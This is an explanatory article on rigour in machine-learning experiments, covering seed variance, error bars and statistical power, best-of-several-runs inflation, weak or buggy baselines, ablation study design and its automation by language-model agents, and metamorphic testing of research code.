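A program that trains a network chooses the initial weights and the order of the training examples at random, and often alters the examples at random too. Researchers also pick one of many possible splits of the data and one set of hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate chosen before training. Language models add another source of variation because they usually sample their answers, so a model can get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next.

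Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured sources of variance one at a time on five tasks, mostly with 200 runs per source. Resampling the data caused the most variance. Changing the initial weights usually caused less than half as much, about the same as changing the data order or repeating the tuning. Researchers who change only the initial weights therefore miss most of the variance.

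A seed sets the starting point of a random-number generator, but a program can have several generators. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), the seed controlled the initial weights but not the shuffling of the data, so all three runs saw the training examples in the same order. The paper therefore calls its standard deviations a lower bound. In *WinDOM* (2026), the seed determined which 8,000 prompts the model trained on, their order and the sampling of answers. All three runs started from the same partly trained model, so the spread in their scores (at most 0.9 percentage points) does not include variation from the earlier training.

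Even with every seed fixed, results can differ between machines. Bouthillier and colleagues got different results from different graphics processors and software versions, and could make only four of their five tasks exactly repeatable. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran the same models on five computing clusters. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 questions, one model's score varied by up to 8 points and another's by up to 6.

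Researchers often repeat only the test, because repeating the training takes far more compute, and this can make a result look more certain than it is. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a change to a training method meant to make models' answers more consistent. Consistency rose by 1.8 points with one training seed (95% interval 1.4 to 2.3), but by only 0.2 points with a second. The interval covered only noise in the evaluation, while changing the training seed alone moved the score by 1.3 to 2.8 points. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variance from training was about twice the sampling variance researchers usually report.

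### Error bars for a difference

The standard deviation describes how far single runs typically fall from their average. Additional runs give a better estimate of it but don't make it smaller. The standard error describes the uncertainty of the average itself, and it shrinks as the number of runs k grows:

standard error of an average = σ / √k

standard error of a difference = √(σ_A² / k + σ_B² / k)

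Suppose two methods each have a standard deviation of 1 point across seeds, and researchers run each three times. The standard error of the difference is √(1/3 + 1/3), or 0.82 points. If the new method averages 1 point higher, the 95% interval for its advantage runs from −0.6 to 2.6 points (1 ± 1.96 × 0.82). This result is compatible with no gain, and the observed difference would have to reach about 1.6 points to rule that out. This calculation assumes that the researchers know the standard deviation. If they estimate it from the same six runs, the difference must be about 2.3 points to pass a t-test at the same level.

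A table that reports "± 1" should state what the 1 measures, because with three runs the standard deviation is 1.7 times the standard error.

Power is the chance that a test will detect a real gain. In the example, a true gain of 1 point would pass the 1.6-point threshold only 23% of the time, and whenever it did, the measured gain would be exaggerated. The number of runs per method needed to detect a gain 80% of the time is approximately

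k ≈ 2 × (2.8 × σ / gain)²

If scores have a standard deviation of 1 point across runs, detecting a gain of 1 point takes 16 runs per method, and detecting a gain of half a point takes 63. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) applies this kind of calculation to reinforcement learning, where researchers commonly used five seeds or fewer.

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, suggest a check that works as a positive control. Researchers artificially raise their existing scores by 25%, then resample many times to see how often a significance test detects the gain. If the test rarely detects it, they need more runs.

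### Pairing, resampling and many comparisons

Pairing can reduce the standard error without additional runs. Researchers give both methods the same seed, data split and test questions, subtract the scores pair by pair, and calculate the standard error from the differences. Anything that raises or lowers both scores equally cancels out.

*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) ran two reinforcement learning methods, VEPO and GRPO, on the same three seeds. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, VEPO was ahead by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points. The standard error of its average lead is 0.44 points if the six runs are treated as independent, and 0.10 if they are paired by seed. The second figure is rough because it comes from only three pairs. Pairing also helps only if a seed affects both methods similarly. In the experiment on consistent answers, the gains were 1.8 and 0.2 points, a wide difference even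 though each comparison used a shared seed.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from sampling a model's answers, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Asking the same 30 questions many times reduces only the prediction noise. Pairing the models' results by question can reduce the data noise, because models with similar scores tend to fail on the same questions.

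Researchers who don't want to assume a bell-shaped spread can calculate a bootstrap interval.

1. From the k scores of one method, draw k scores at random, allowing repeats.
2. Do the same for the other method and record the difference between the two averages.
3. Repeat this about 10,000 times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

A bootstrap interval based on three runs per method is crude and usually too narrow, because resampling three scores gives only ten possible combinations for each method. When runs are few and their scores vary, a correctly calibrated interval can be very wide. Henderson and colleagues compared two algorithms on a simulated walking task and found that one scored 44% higher, with a bootstrap interval for that advantage from −81% to 112%.

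Papers often compare methods on several benchmarks, and each added test raises the chance of a false positive, as does trying several variants of an analysis. With six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 26%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.8% here, so a gain must be 2.64 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. Bouthillier and colleagues note that the correction becomes very strict with many contestants. In a competition with hundreds of entries, the choice of winner is partly arbitrary.

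### The best of several runs

Some researchers run a method several times and report the highest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 1 point, that adds about 1.5 points without any improvement in the method.

*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured this inflation on 1,965 datasets. The results for random forests, which average many randomised decision trees, closely matched the theory.

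| Runs | Expected excess of the best run, in standard deviations | Measured excess for random forests (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.016 |
| 25 | 1.97 | 0.021 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.026 |

Dividing the third column by the second gives the implied standard deviation across seeds, which is about 0.01 in every row. Logistic regression showed no inflation because it gives the same result with every seed. In another experiment in the paper, taking the best of ten runs added 0.045 on average, so the size of the effect varies considerably between set-ups.

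Researchers can search for a lucky seed without meaning to. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) tried 10,000 seeds for one image classifier and found an accuracy gap of nearly 2 points between the best and the worst. It notes that teams working on similar methods can carry out such a search collectively if each tries a few seeds and the team with the best result publishes.

Choosing the best-scoring checkpoint, prompt or version of a system inflates the reported score, just as choosing the best seed does. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies systems that repeatedly revise themselves and keep versions that score well on a validation set. It measures the inflation by subtracting the final system's accuracy on 600 held-out items from its accuracy on the validation set. The general remedy is to choose the winner and then score it again with new seeds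 or data.

### What repeated runs have shown

In 2017, Henderson and colleagues ran one reinforcement learning algorithm ten times on a simulated running task, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves in each group. The two average curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016), so a researcher comparing two methods with five runs each could mistake seed variation for an improvement.

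Four years later, Bouthillier and colleagues simulated pairs of methods, using the amounts of noise they had measured, to estimate how often common ways of comparing methods give the wrong answer. Comparing one run of each method gave false positives in about 10% of cases and missed about 75% of meaningful improvements. Averaging 50 runs and requiring a gain as large as a typical published improvement reduced false positives to below 5% but missed about 90% of meaningful improvements. This was mainly because the fixed threshold wasn't adjusted for the precision of a 50-run average.

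They instead estimate the probability that method A beats method B in a single paired run. They accept A as better if a bootstrap interval for this probability lies entirely above 50% and extends above 75%. This test gave about 5% false positives and missed about 30% of improvements. The 75% threshold is a convention that fitted their five tasks, and other fields might need a different one.

Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the seed for sampling answers. Scores varied by many points on small benchmarks such as AIME 2024, where one question is worth 3.3 points. They recommend at least ten runs on benchmarks of this size.

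They then re-tested published models under identical conditions. Several teams had applied reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small reasoning model that scored 28.7% on AIME 2024 and 22.3% on AIME 2025. Readers can use the published averages and standard deviations from ten runs to calculate each gain in standard errors.

| Model | Gain on AIME 2024 | Standard errors | Gain on AIME 2025 | Standard errors |
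|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS2 | 2.6 points | 0.9 | 0.4 points | 0.2 |
| STILL-3 | 6.0 points | 2.6 | 1.7 points | 0.7 |
| FastCuRL | 7.6 points | 3.7 | 4.7 points | 2.3 |
| DeepScaleR | 8.3 points | 3.2 | 8.0 points | 3.7 |

The study used six benchmarks, so the corrected threshold is 2.64. Only DeepScaleR passes it on both exams, while FastCuRL passes only on AIME 2024. Hochlehnert and colleagues also found robust gains only for DeepScaleR, and suspected that FastCuRL's gain was partly overfitting to existing benchmarks. Without the correction, STILL-3 would also have passed on AIME 2024, and FastCuRL would have passed on both exams.

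These ten runs repeated the test but not the training. They can show that the published DeepScaleR model is better than its starting point, but not that training again with the same method would produce an equally good model.

Repeating a training run with a different seed can turn a gain into a loss. In *Phantom Gains* (2026), a model trained on its own most common answers gained 4.0 points with one seed but lost 2.8 and 1.0 points with two others. Another self-training method, STaR, gained between 5.6 and 6.9 points with all three seeds. Averages over several benchmarks are usually steadier than single scores. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), three GRPO runs differed by up to 2.3 points on AIME 2024 but by only 0.7 on the average of six benchmarks.

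Agents' scores on long tasks also vary between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts by language model agents to fix real software bugs. An agent's score differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove randomness from the choice of words. The gains of 2 or 3 points that many papers report from a single run could therefore be noise.

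### Equal tuning and copied numbers

More runs don't help if the baseline is badly tuned. Repeating an unfair comparison only measures the unfair difference more precisely.

Tuning means trying many hyperparameter settings and keeping the best, so a method generally scores higher the more settings its developers try. An equal tuning budget gives each method the same number of trials, with search ranges wide enough to include good settings for each. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) found that in reinforcement learning, hyperparameters caused more variation than seeds in 92% of its combinations of algorithm and dataset, or 83% without outliers. On continuous-control tasks, the ranking of algorithms took more trials to settle than their best scores did. The paper suggests 25 to 50 trials as a compromise.

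A comparison can be unfair even when every method gets the same number of trials. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) trained agents with three types of reward, using three seeds for each. One type had the highest average when all runs stopped at the same point, but another did when some seeds could train for longer. Methods can also match in training data but differ in computing time, so a paper has to state which it held constant.

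Copying a baseline's score from an earlier paper avoids having to run it, but the score may come from different test conditions. Hochlehnert and colleagues examined reasoning models whose developers had averaged results over anywhere from 1 to 64 answers per question and limited answers to between 3,000 and 32,768 tokens (pieces of text). A copied score can also carry an old mistake into many new papers.

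*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) traced low baseline scores in metric learning to a 2016 paper. Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, and its two classic methods compare images in pairs or in threes. The 2016 paper implemented both badly. Its version of the pair method used only 16 of the 496 possible pairs in a batch of 32 images, and it set an important parameter of the three-image method to 1, when the best value is around 0.1. Most later papers cited the resulting low scores instead of running the methods themselves, and many claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of the pair method.

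### How many gains survived

Musgrave and colleagues tested 14 metric learning methods published between 2006 and 2019. When they used the same network for each method, tuned each over 50 rounds and averaged ten training runs, the differences between methods mostly disappeared. On a dataset of bird photographs, the pair method from 2006 ranked a correct match first 68.1% of the time, more often than any of the newer methods. On car photographs, the best newer method reached 85.5%, compared with 81.8% for the pair method. The confidence intervals were less than half a point, so that gain is real, but it is far smaller than the published gains.

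Recommender systems, which suggest films or products, had a similar problem. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) examined 18 neural recommenders from leading conferences and could reproduce the results of only seven. They compared those seven with simple methods, such as recommending what similar users liked, and tried 35 settings for each simple method. The simple methods often beat six of the seven. The remaining one beat them but didn't consistently beat a well-tuned linear model. On one dataset, recommending the most popular items to everyone put the right item in the top five 54% of the time, compared with 42% for a neural recommender.

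Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues kept the published settings for the neural methods and tuned only the simple ones. They considered this fair because they used the same datasets and code as the original papers, but more tuning might have helped some of the neural methods. Their longer follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019), calls most of the claimed advances "phantom progress" and adds that the causes are not specific to deep learning.

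In physics, researchers train networks to solve the equations of fluid flow faster than standard numerical methods. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, found 76 papers that claimed to have done this, and judged that 60 of them used a weak baseline. They applied two rules: compare methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, and choose an efficient standard method for the equation in question. The first rule matters because a standard solver can run much faster at lower accuracy, so comparing a rough network with a precise solver exaggerates the network's speed.

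McGreivy and Hakim re-ran ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, which beat the network in seven. In one case, a network reported to be 12 times faster was 35 to 500 times slower. In the other three comparisons, the network kept a smaller advantage, such as 7 times faster instead of 1,000. Most of the ten papers were highly cited and covered simpler problems, so the proportion may not apply to the field as a whole.

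Later work on language models has found the same pattern. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training. Careful tuning of AdamW, the usual choice, removed most of the speed advantages that developers had claimed for the alternatives. At 1.2 billion parameters, the largest size tested, the best alternative was only 1.1 times as fast. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) gave the newer optimizer Muon and other optimizers equal tuning and five paired seeds. Muon learned more from the same amount of data in all four tests, but whether it also did so in the same amount of time depended on factors such as model size and implementation.

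LoRA adapts a language model with little compute by training a small set of added weights. Researchers have proposed many variants as improvements. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) re-tuned ten LoRA methods and found that the original often matched or beat the others. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) provides an explanation. Some variants do better than the original at low learning rates, but their advantage shrinks as the rate approaches the original's best value, so a comparison at one low rate would favour them.

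Some gains survive re-tuning of the baselines. *Adaptation Circuits for Compute-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) re-tuned its baselines for each training length, trying five learning rates, and its method stayed 0.7 to 1.0 points ahead. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning caught up with a newer method on two tasks after proper tuning but still trailed it on a third.

*Automating ML for Science* (2026) tested more directly whether tuning alone could explain an AI agent's improvements on published scientific models. The researchers gave the same agent the same time and hardware but let it change only hyperparameters. It did worse than the unrestricted agent on every benchmark tested. On Mars-Bench, tuning alone brought less than a tenth of the gain (4.3 against 46.4), because the unrestricted agent had replaced the main network. Developers had already tuned half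 of the 20 published models, so those baselines weren't weak.

### When repetition costs too much

The main objection to repeated runs is the compute they require. A developer who uses most of a computing budget to train one large model can't train it 16 times.

Bouthillier and colleagues tested a cheaper procedure. Ideally, researchers would tune a method afresh for every repeat, which takes k × T training runs for k repeats and T tuning trials. If they tune once and reuse the settings, they need only k + T. This reduced the computing time for 100 repeats from 1,070 hours to 21. The drawback is that repeats with shared settings aren't independent. If their scores have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is

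σ² / k + ((k − 1) / k) × ρσ²

The second term doesn't vanish as k grows. At ρ = 0.5, even 100 such runs are equivalent to only about two independent ones. Varying more of the random choices lowers the correlation without extra computation. In the experiments, 100 runs that varied only the initial weights were equivalent to about two independent runs at best. When the data split and all the other choices except the tuning also varied, 100 runs were equivalent to between two and 100 independent runs, depending on the task.

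Another option is to measure the noise once and use that estimate to judge many single runs. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), which compares 54 ways of dividing text into pieces, estimates the standard deviation from runs that differ only in their seed. It then counts a difference between two runs as real only if it is at least about twice the standard deviation expected for such differences. If the standard deviation of each run were 1 point, the threshold would be 2.8 points. Developers of large models could estimate the noise on smaller ones, but they would have to assume it is similar at full size.

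A single training run can still support some claims. If a solver is 35 times slower than its competitor, no plausible choice of seed will reverse the order. One successful run can also show that a result is possible. If the claim is about one finished model, variation between training runs is irrelevant, although noise from the test questions and sampled answers still matters. Claims that a training method is better by a point or two need repeated training runs.

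### When the baseline itself is broken

A researcher who re-implements an old method can introduce a bug that weakens the baseline and makes it easy to beat. Henderson and colleagues ran three public implementations of the same reinforcement learning algorithm with the same network and settings. On the running task, the average scores were 1,939, 834 and 205. A new method that scored 1,000 would have beaten two of these implementations but scored only about half as high as the third.

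They recommend a positive control, which means checking that a re-implementation matches the original code's results. However, the metric learning case shows that a published score can be too low. Researchers should therefore reproduce the published score first, then tune the baseline to see how much higher it can go. Publishing the baseline's code and settings also lets the older method's developers point out mistakes.

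### From seeds to a verdict by script

A script can automate most of the repetition. It can start the runs, give each pair of methods the same seed and data split, and calculate the differences, intervals and corrections. It can also log every run, including the discarded ones, so that readers can tell whether a score is an average or the best of ten.

The script should first test the seeds. Bouthillier and colleagues tested each source of variation with five seeds, running each seed five times, to confirm that the same seed always gave the same result. They also interrupted and resumed training to see whether the results changed. These tests uncovered many bugs. Comparing the order of the training examples under two different seeds would have revealed the fault in *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough*, and one line of code can fix it.

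A script can just as easily run the same number of tuning trials for every method and flag any baseline that falls short of its published score. Choosing the right baseline is harder to automate, and a gain over the wrong one is misleading even if the script tunes it perfectly. McGreivy and Hakim needed expertise in numerical methods to know which solver was efficient for each equation, and they advise researchers without that expertise to consult a specialist.

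## Ablation studies and their automation

A gain that persists across repeated runs and against a re-tuned baseline is probably real, but it may come from a different part of the system than the paper claims. Researchers look for the source with an ablation study, removing or replacing components and measuring the score again.

*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) complains that many papers propose several changes at once without testing which of them matter. Sometimes only one change produces the gain. The long list then makes it look as if the researchers did more work, when they did too little, and readers wrongly conclude that they need every change. In one example, several papers had credited their improvements to complex new architectures, but when Melis and colleagues tuned all the models equally well, the plain LSTM, a 1997 network for text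 and other sequences, performed best.

### Four designs

| Design | Versions to train for n components | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one component from the full system | n + 1 | What the full system would lose without it |
| Add one component to a bare system | n + 1 | What it achieves without the others |
| Replace one component with a neutral substitute | n + 1 | What its particular design adds to a plain part of the same size |
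| Full factorial | 2ⁿ | The effect of each component in every combination of the others |

Removal is also called leave-one-out, and *InstaSHAP* (2025) uses "leave-one-in" for the design that adds one component. With ten components, either design requires 11 versions, while a full factorial requires 1,024. A neutral substitute for a special layer might be an ordinary layer with the same number of parameters.

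### Components that overlap or depend on each other

Suppose a system scores 80 with components A and B, 79 with only one of them, and 70 with neither. Removing one component at a time makes each appear to contribute 1 point, although together they contribute 10. A developer who trusted those figures might drop both, expecting to lose 2 points, and lose 10. Adding one component at a time to the bare system overstates their combined contribution, because each appears to contribute 9 points, or 18 in total.

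The interaction measures how much the value of one component depends on the other:

80 − 79 − 79 + 70 = −8

Each component adds 8 fewer points when the other is present. Researchers can detect this only if they also train a version with neither component.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, divides the credit by averaging what each component adds to the score over every possible order of adding them. If A comes first, it raises the score from 70 to 79 and B adds the last point. If B comes first, A adds only 1 point. A's average is (9 + 1) / 2 = 5 points, and so is B's, so together they account for the full 10-point gain. The number of orders grows quickly with more components, but the calculation needs only the 2ⁿ versions of a full factorial.

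Removing A would lower performance by only 1 point, even though its Shapley value is 5. *MinShap* (2026) points out that a feature can have a positive Shapley value even if it is redundant given the others. The removal figure is therefore the right one for deciding whether to simplify a system, provided that the developer measures again after each removal.

Overlap like this occurs in real systems. *ModelLens* (2026), which describes a tool for choosing a model for a task, found that a model's name and its written description each helped considerably alone but added less when the other was present. Removing one at a time hid this overlap. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an extreme case where a team of language model agents includes exact copies. Removing an agent that has a copy changes nothing because the copy still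 does the same work.

Removing components one at a time overstates their contributions when they only work together. If A and B each leave the score at 70 when used alone but raise it to 80 together, removing either one lowers the score by 10 points, so the two are credited with 20 points in total for a 10-point gain.

### A factorial study of two algorithms

The reinforcement learning algorithm PPO replaced an earlier one, TRPO, in much of the field. Researchers generally attributed PPO's better scores to its clipping rule, which is meant to keep each update small. But the standard PPO program also contained nine smaller features that TRPO lacked, such as rescaling the rewards and gradually lowering the learning rate. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2020) tested both algorithms with and without such features on three simulated robots, averaging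 each result over at least 80 trained agents.

| Algorithm | Extras | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | No | 2,043 | 2,791 | 586 |
| TRPO | Yes | 2,466 | 3,050 | 1,030 |
| PPO | No | 2,142 | 2,735 | 674 |
| PPO | Yes | 2,513 | 3,292 | 806 |

On Hopper, full PPO scores 470 points more than plain TRPO. Averaged over the two orders of making the changes, the extras account for 397 of those points and the change of algorithm for 73. On Humanoid, switching from TRPO to PPO gains 88 points without the extras but loses 224 with them, so which algorithm is better depends on the rest of the program. This comparison slightly favours TRPO, because Engstrom and colleagues searched for its best combination of extras and gave it one extra that PPO didn't have.

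They also removed the clipping rule from PPO and searched for the extras that worked best without it. The resulting algorithm matched full PPO on Humanoid and came close on Hopper, but scored 13% lower on Walker2d, a difference too large to be noise. Clipping may therefore contribute something there, though less than its reputation suggested.

In another experiment, they trained PPO with all 16 combinations of four extras, using five seeds and choosing the best learning rate for each combination. They lacked the computing resources to include the other five, which would have raised the number of combinations to 512.

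### Retraining, re-tuning and the budget

The ablation that takes the least compute is switching off a component in a trained model. This shows whether that model relies on the component, but not whether the method needs it. The model's other parts have learned to work with the component, and a model trained without it from the start might do just as well. Supporting a claim about the method therefore requires retraining without the component.

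The retrained version also needs its own tuning. A learning rate that suits the full system may be too high once a stabilising layer is removed. If researchers keep the old settings, the ablated version becomes a badly tuned baseline, and the missing component gets credit for a performance gap caused by the tuning.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried at least three learning rates for each ablation of a small language model. They measured how much computation each newer component saved in reaching the same prediction error. If the separate gains from four components introduced since 2017 multiplied, together they would have made training 3.55 times as efficient, but the measured figure was 1.33. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would run worse than it did in the Model T, so the swap would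 exaggerate how much engines have improved.

The size of this discrepancy depends on the method. The 1.33 comes from trend lines fitted across models of several sizes, and individual training runs gave 2.7. Both figures are below 3.55, so multiplying the separate gains overestimated the total.

A component's value can also change with the amount of computation used. In the same study, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a Transformer to reach one level of error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. A small-scale ablation would therefore have underestimated the benefit of changing architecture. The benefit of the four newer components barely changed with scale, but the study only tested this in models of up to 29 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards.

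A careful ablation can establish that a component matters in the system tested, with the data and budget used. It doesn't explain why the component matters, and finding out whether it matters elsewhere takes further experiments. Lipton and Steinhardt mention batch normalisation, a widely used layer that rescales a network's internal signals. Its inventors suggested that it works by keeping the distribution of those signals stable during training, and later papers repeated this as fact, although some evidence points to other causes. Removing the layer can show that it helps, but the score would drop whichever explanation was right. Lipton and Steinhardt call ablation "neither necessary nor sufficient" for understanding a method, and also recommend testing the method's robustness and examining its errors.

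### Planning ablations with language models

Automating an ablation study involves choosing what to remove and then removing it. *AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) tests the first step. For 83 published papers, a language model received the text up to the end of the method section and proposed five ablations, which the benchmark compared with those the researchers had run. For 350 conference submissions, the model received the whole paper and proposed two missing ablations, which the benchmark compared with the reviewers' requests.

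GPT-5.4, the best model tested, found 52% of the published ablations and 37% of the requested ones, or 45% on average. Only about a third of its proposals matched a published or requested ablation. Models given tools and several steps to work in did no better than models given a single prompt.

Some proposals that matched no published ablation were still valuable, but too few to explain much of the shortfall. In a check on 21 of the papers, 58 of the model's 105 proposals matched a published ablation, and only seven of the other 47 were valuable. Models found components to remove more easily than components to replace, which also require a sensible alternative. When they suggested modifications, they often varied a numerical setting instead of replacing a main component.

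Ten doctoral students outperformed GPT-5.4 on the first task, with an F1 score of 0.66 against 0.43. Each student could choose one of 15 papers, so they may have picked familiar topics. Newer models may have narrowed the gap.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AbGen*, made the task easier by telling the model which component to ablate. They also gave it the paper's background, method and main results, and asked it to describe a suitable experiment. The benchmark has 1,500 such tasks from 807 papers on language processing. Experts rated the designs from 1 to 5 for importance, soundness and consistency with the paper. Designs by human experts averaged 4.80, though on only 20 tasks, and those by the best model, DeepSeek-R1-0528, averaged 4.11.

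One common mistake was to ablate only part of the named component, which can make the component look less important than it is. On 20 of GPT-4o's failed designs, the average soundness rating rose from 2.0 to 4.6 after a researcher gave feedback of up to 50 words. Some of that rise might have occurred without the feedback, because the researchers had selected unusually bad designs and didn't report a rewrite without feedback for comparison.

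Language models were poor judges of these designs. The automatic judge rated DeepSeek's designs as highly as the human ones, and its ratings of individual designs correlated at only 0.19 with the experts' ratings. The best of 14 judges reached 0.31. The judges in *AblationBench* agreed with people more often, probably because they only had to decide whether two descriptions referred to the same experiment. An automated system can therefore check its plan against a list more reliably than it can grade the plan's quality.

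### Reproducing a repository and then ablating it

*AblateCell* (Xia, Yao and colleagues, 2026) automated the whole ablation process for three published programs that predict how cells respond to genetic changes and other disturbances. Its agent first installs a program and reruns the original evaluation. It then proposes ablations based on the paper and the code, makes each edit in a separate copy, retrains the model and records the result. To save computing time, it tries untested components first and then favours those with large effects so far.

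They compared it with two general coding agents and six human experts, who had two hours per task and up to five attempts to debug each experiment.

| Share of tasks completed | Human experts | Mini-SWE-Agent | RepoMaster | AblateCell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing the original | 72.3% | 15.7% | 69.4% | 96.3% |
| Running the ablations | 80.0% | 45.8% | 41.6% | 92.0% |
| Both | 59.0% | 9.7% | 33.3% | 88.9% |

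AblateCell had a database of knowledge about these programs that the two coding agents lacked. Without the database, AblateCell completed 70.2% of tasks, still more than the experts did within their time limit. These figures count runs that finished without human help, whether or not the ablation was a fair test.

The agent also identified 14 of the 15 most critical components (93.3%), counting five per program. A simple rule found six and random choice found two. The specialists who wrote the answer key had reviewed ablation results before ranking the components, so the score partly measures whether the agent and the specialists interpreted such results the same way.

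Xia and colleagues count a component as critical if ablating it changes the score by at least 5% in either direction. This criterion measures sensitivity, so a component can count as critical even if removing it improves the result. In the program GEARS, the component with the highest average reward in the agent's search was one whose ablation reduced the error by up to 4.9%. Whether a component counts as critical also depends on which score is used. Ablating another GEARS component raised the squared error by 89.7% but lowered the correlation between predictions and measurements only from 0.9875 to 0.9755, or 1.2%. This component is the paper's clearest example of a critical one, yet it misses the 5% threshold on correlation, the paper's stated main measure.

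About half of the agent's failures happened because it couldn't match a component named in the paper to the code. In one case, it made no usable edit in ten attempts. About 30% came from corrupted files, incompatible software or faulty data loading, and 20% from edits that crashed when the program ran, for example because two tables no longer had compatible sizes.

### Removals that only look like contributions

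A crash is easy to notice, as long as the script records it as a missing result and not as a score of zero. An edit that damages the program without stopping it is more dangerous. If an agent deletes a normalisation layer and the next layer receives numbers a hundred times too large, training may fail and the score may drop to chance. The results table would then show a large contribution from normalisation, even if a small adjustment elsewhere would have restored the score. Removing a large component also leaves a smaller network, which might do worse however the component was designed.

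Researchers can make up for the capacity lost when they remove a component by adding a neutral substitute, or by enlarging the rest of the network until both versions have the same number of parameters. They can also compare versions using equal compute. Gundlach and colleagues did this for SwiGLU, a newer activation function that needs more parameters than the older GeLU, and found that SwiGLU was still 1.17 times as efficient as GeLU after accounting for the extra compute.

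A script can list every difference in code and settings between two versions and reject the ablation if anything differs besides the named component and any re-tuned settings. Keeping a separate copy of each version makes this comparison easier. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes an agent that writes its ablations to new files to avoid overwriting the original method, and *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes an ablation agent that clones the program for each variant.

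Another useful control is to run the edited program with the component switched back on. The score should match the original, apart from random variation. If it is lower by more than that, the edit has broken something else in the program.

Ablations also need several seeds, since the effect of removing a component is often small. Interactions need more seeds because an interaction combines four averages instead of two, which doubles the variance. With a standard deviation of 1 point, detecting a 1-point interaction would take about 32 runs of each of the four versions, compared with 16 runs per version for a 1-point difference between two versions. Reporting the largest change from several trials, as the component table in *AblateCell* does, exaggerates effects just as reporting the best of several seeds does.

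## Metamorphic, property-based and training-run tests of research code

A bug that doesn't crash the program can distort any experiment, including a control. Programmers usually test a program on inputs whose correct outputs they know. This rarely works for a program that learns from data, because nobody knows exactly which weights it should end up with or how it should classify a new image. A wrong answer doesn't prove there is a bug either, since a correctly written classifier also makes mistakes. If a bug lowers accuracy from 92% to 90%, nobody will notice unless they know that 92% was possible.

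Researchers can still test such a program against what they know, such as how a particular change in the input should affect its output.

### Metamorphic relations

A metamorphic relation is a rule for how a program's output should change, if at all, when its input changes in a particular way. Suppose a program predicts diabetes from age, weight and blood pressure. If a tester reorders these columns the same way in the training and test data, most methods should make the same predictions. The tester can check this without knowing the correct diagnoses.

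| Change | What should happen | Bug it would expose | Correct program that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the input columns | Predictions stay the same | The program reads the labels from the wrong column | An image network that relies on neighbouring pixels |
| Multiply a test image by a constant | The prediction stays the same | The program normalises training images but not test images | A network that doesn't normalise its inputs |
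| Include every training example twice | The model stays the same | The program adds up errors where it should average them, which halves the relative weight of a penalty on large weights | A classifier that takes a vote among the three nearest examples, since the nearest now has two votes |
| Swap the names of two classes | The predictions swap too | An off-by-one error means the program never predicts the last class | A program that settles ties alphabetically |

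As the last column shows, a tester has to know the method, because a broken relation is evidence of a bug only if correct code would have satisfied it.

For some methods, the relation follows from the mathematics. A linear support vector machine (SVM), an older type of classifier, compares two examples x and z through the sum x₁z₁ + x₂z₂ + x₃z₃ and so on, which doesn't depend on the order of the terms. The rescaling relation holds for programs that subtract each image's mean μ and divide by its standard deviation σ. Multiplying every pixel by a positive constant k also multiplies μ and σ by k, so the constant cancels out:

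(kx − kμ) / (kσ) = (x − μ) / σ

Metamorphic relations for neural networks usually hold only approximately. Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning Based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing*, tested the image network ResNet. They swapped the colour channels or rotated and mirrored all the images, because they couldn't shuffle the pixels freely without separating neighbouring ones. Retraining on the changed images gives different weights, but the test loss (a measure of prediction error) should be similar. Results varied between runs on a graphics processor even with a fixed seed, so they ran everything on an ordinary processor.

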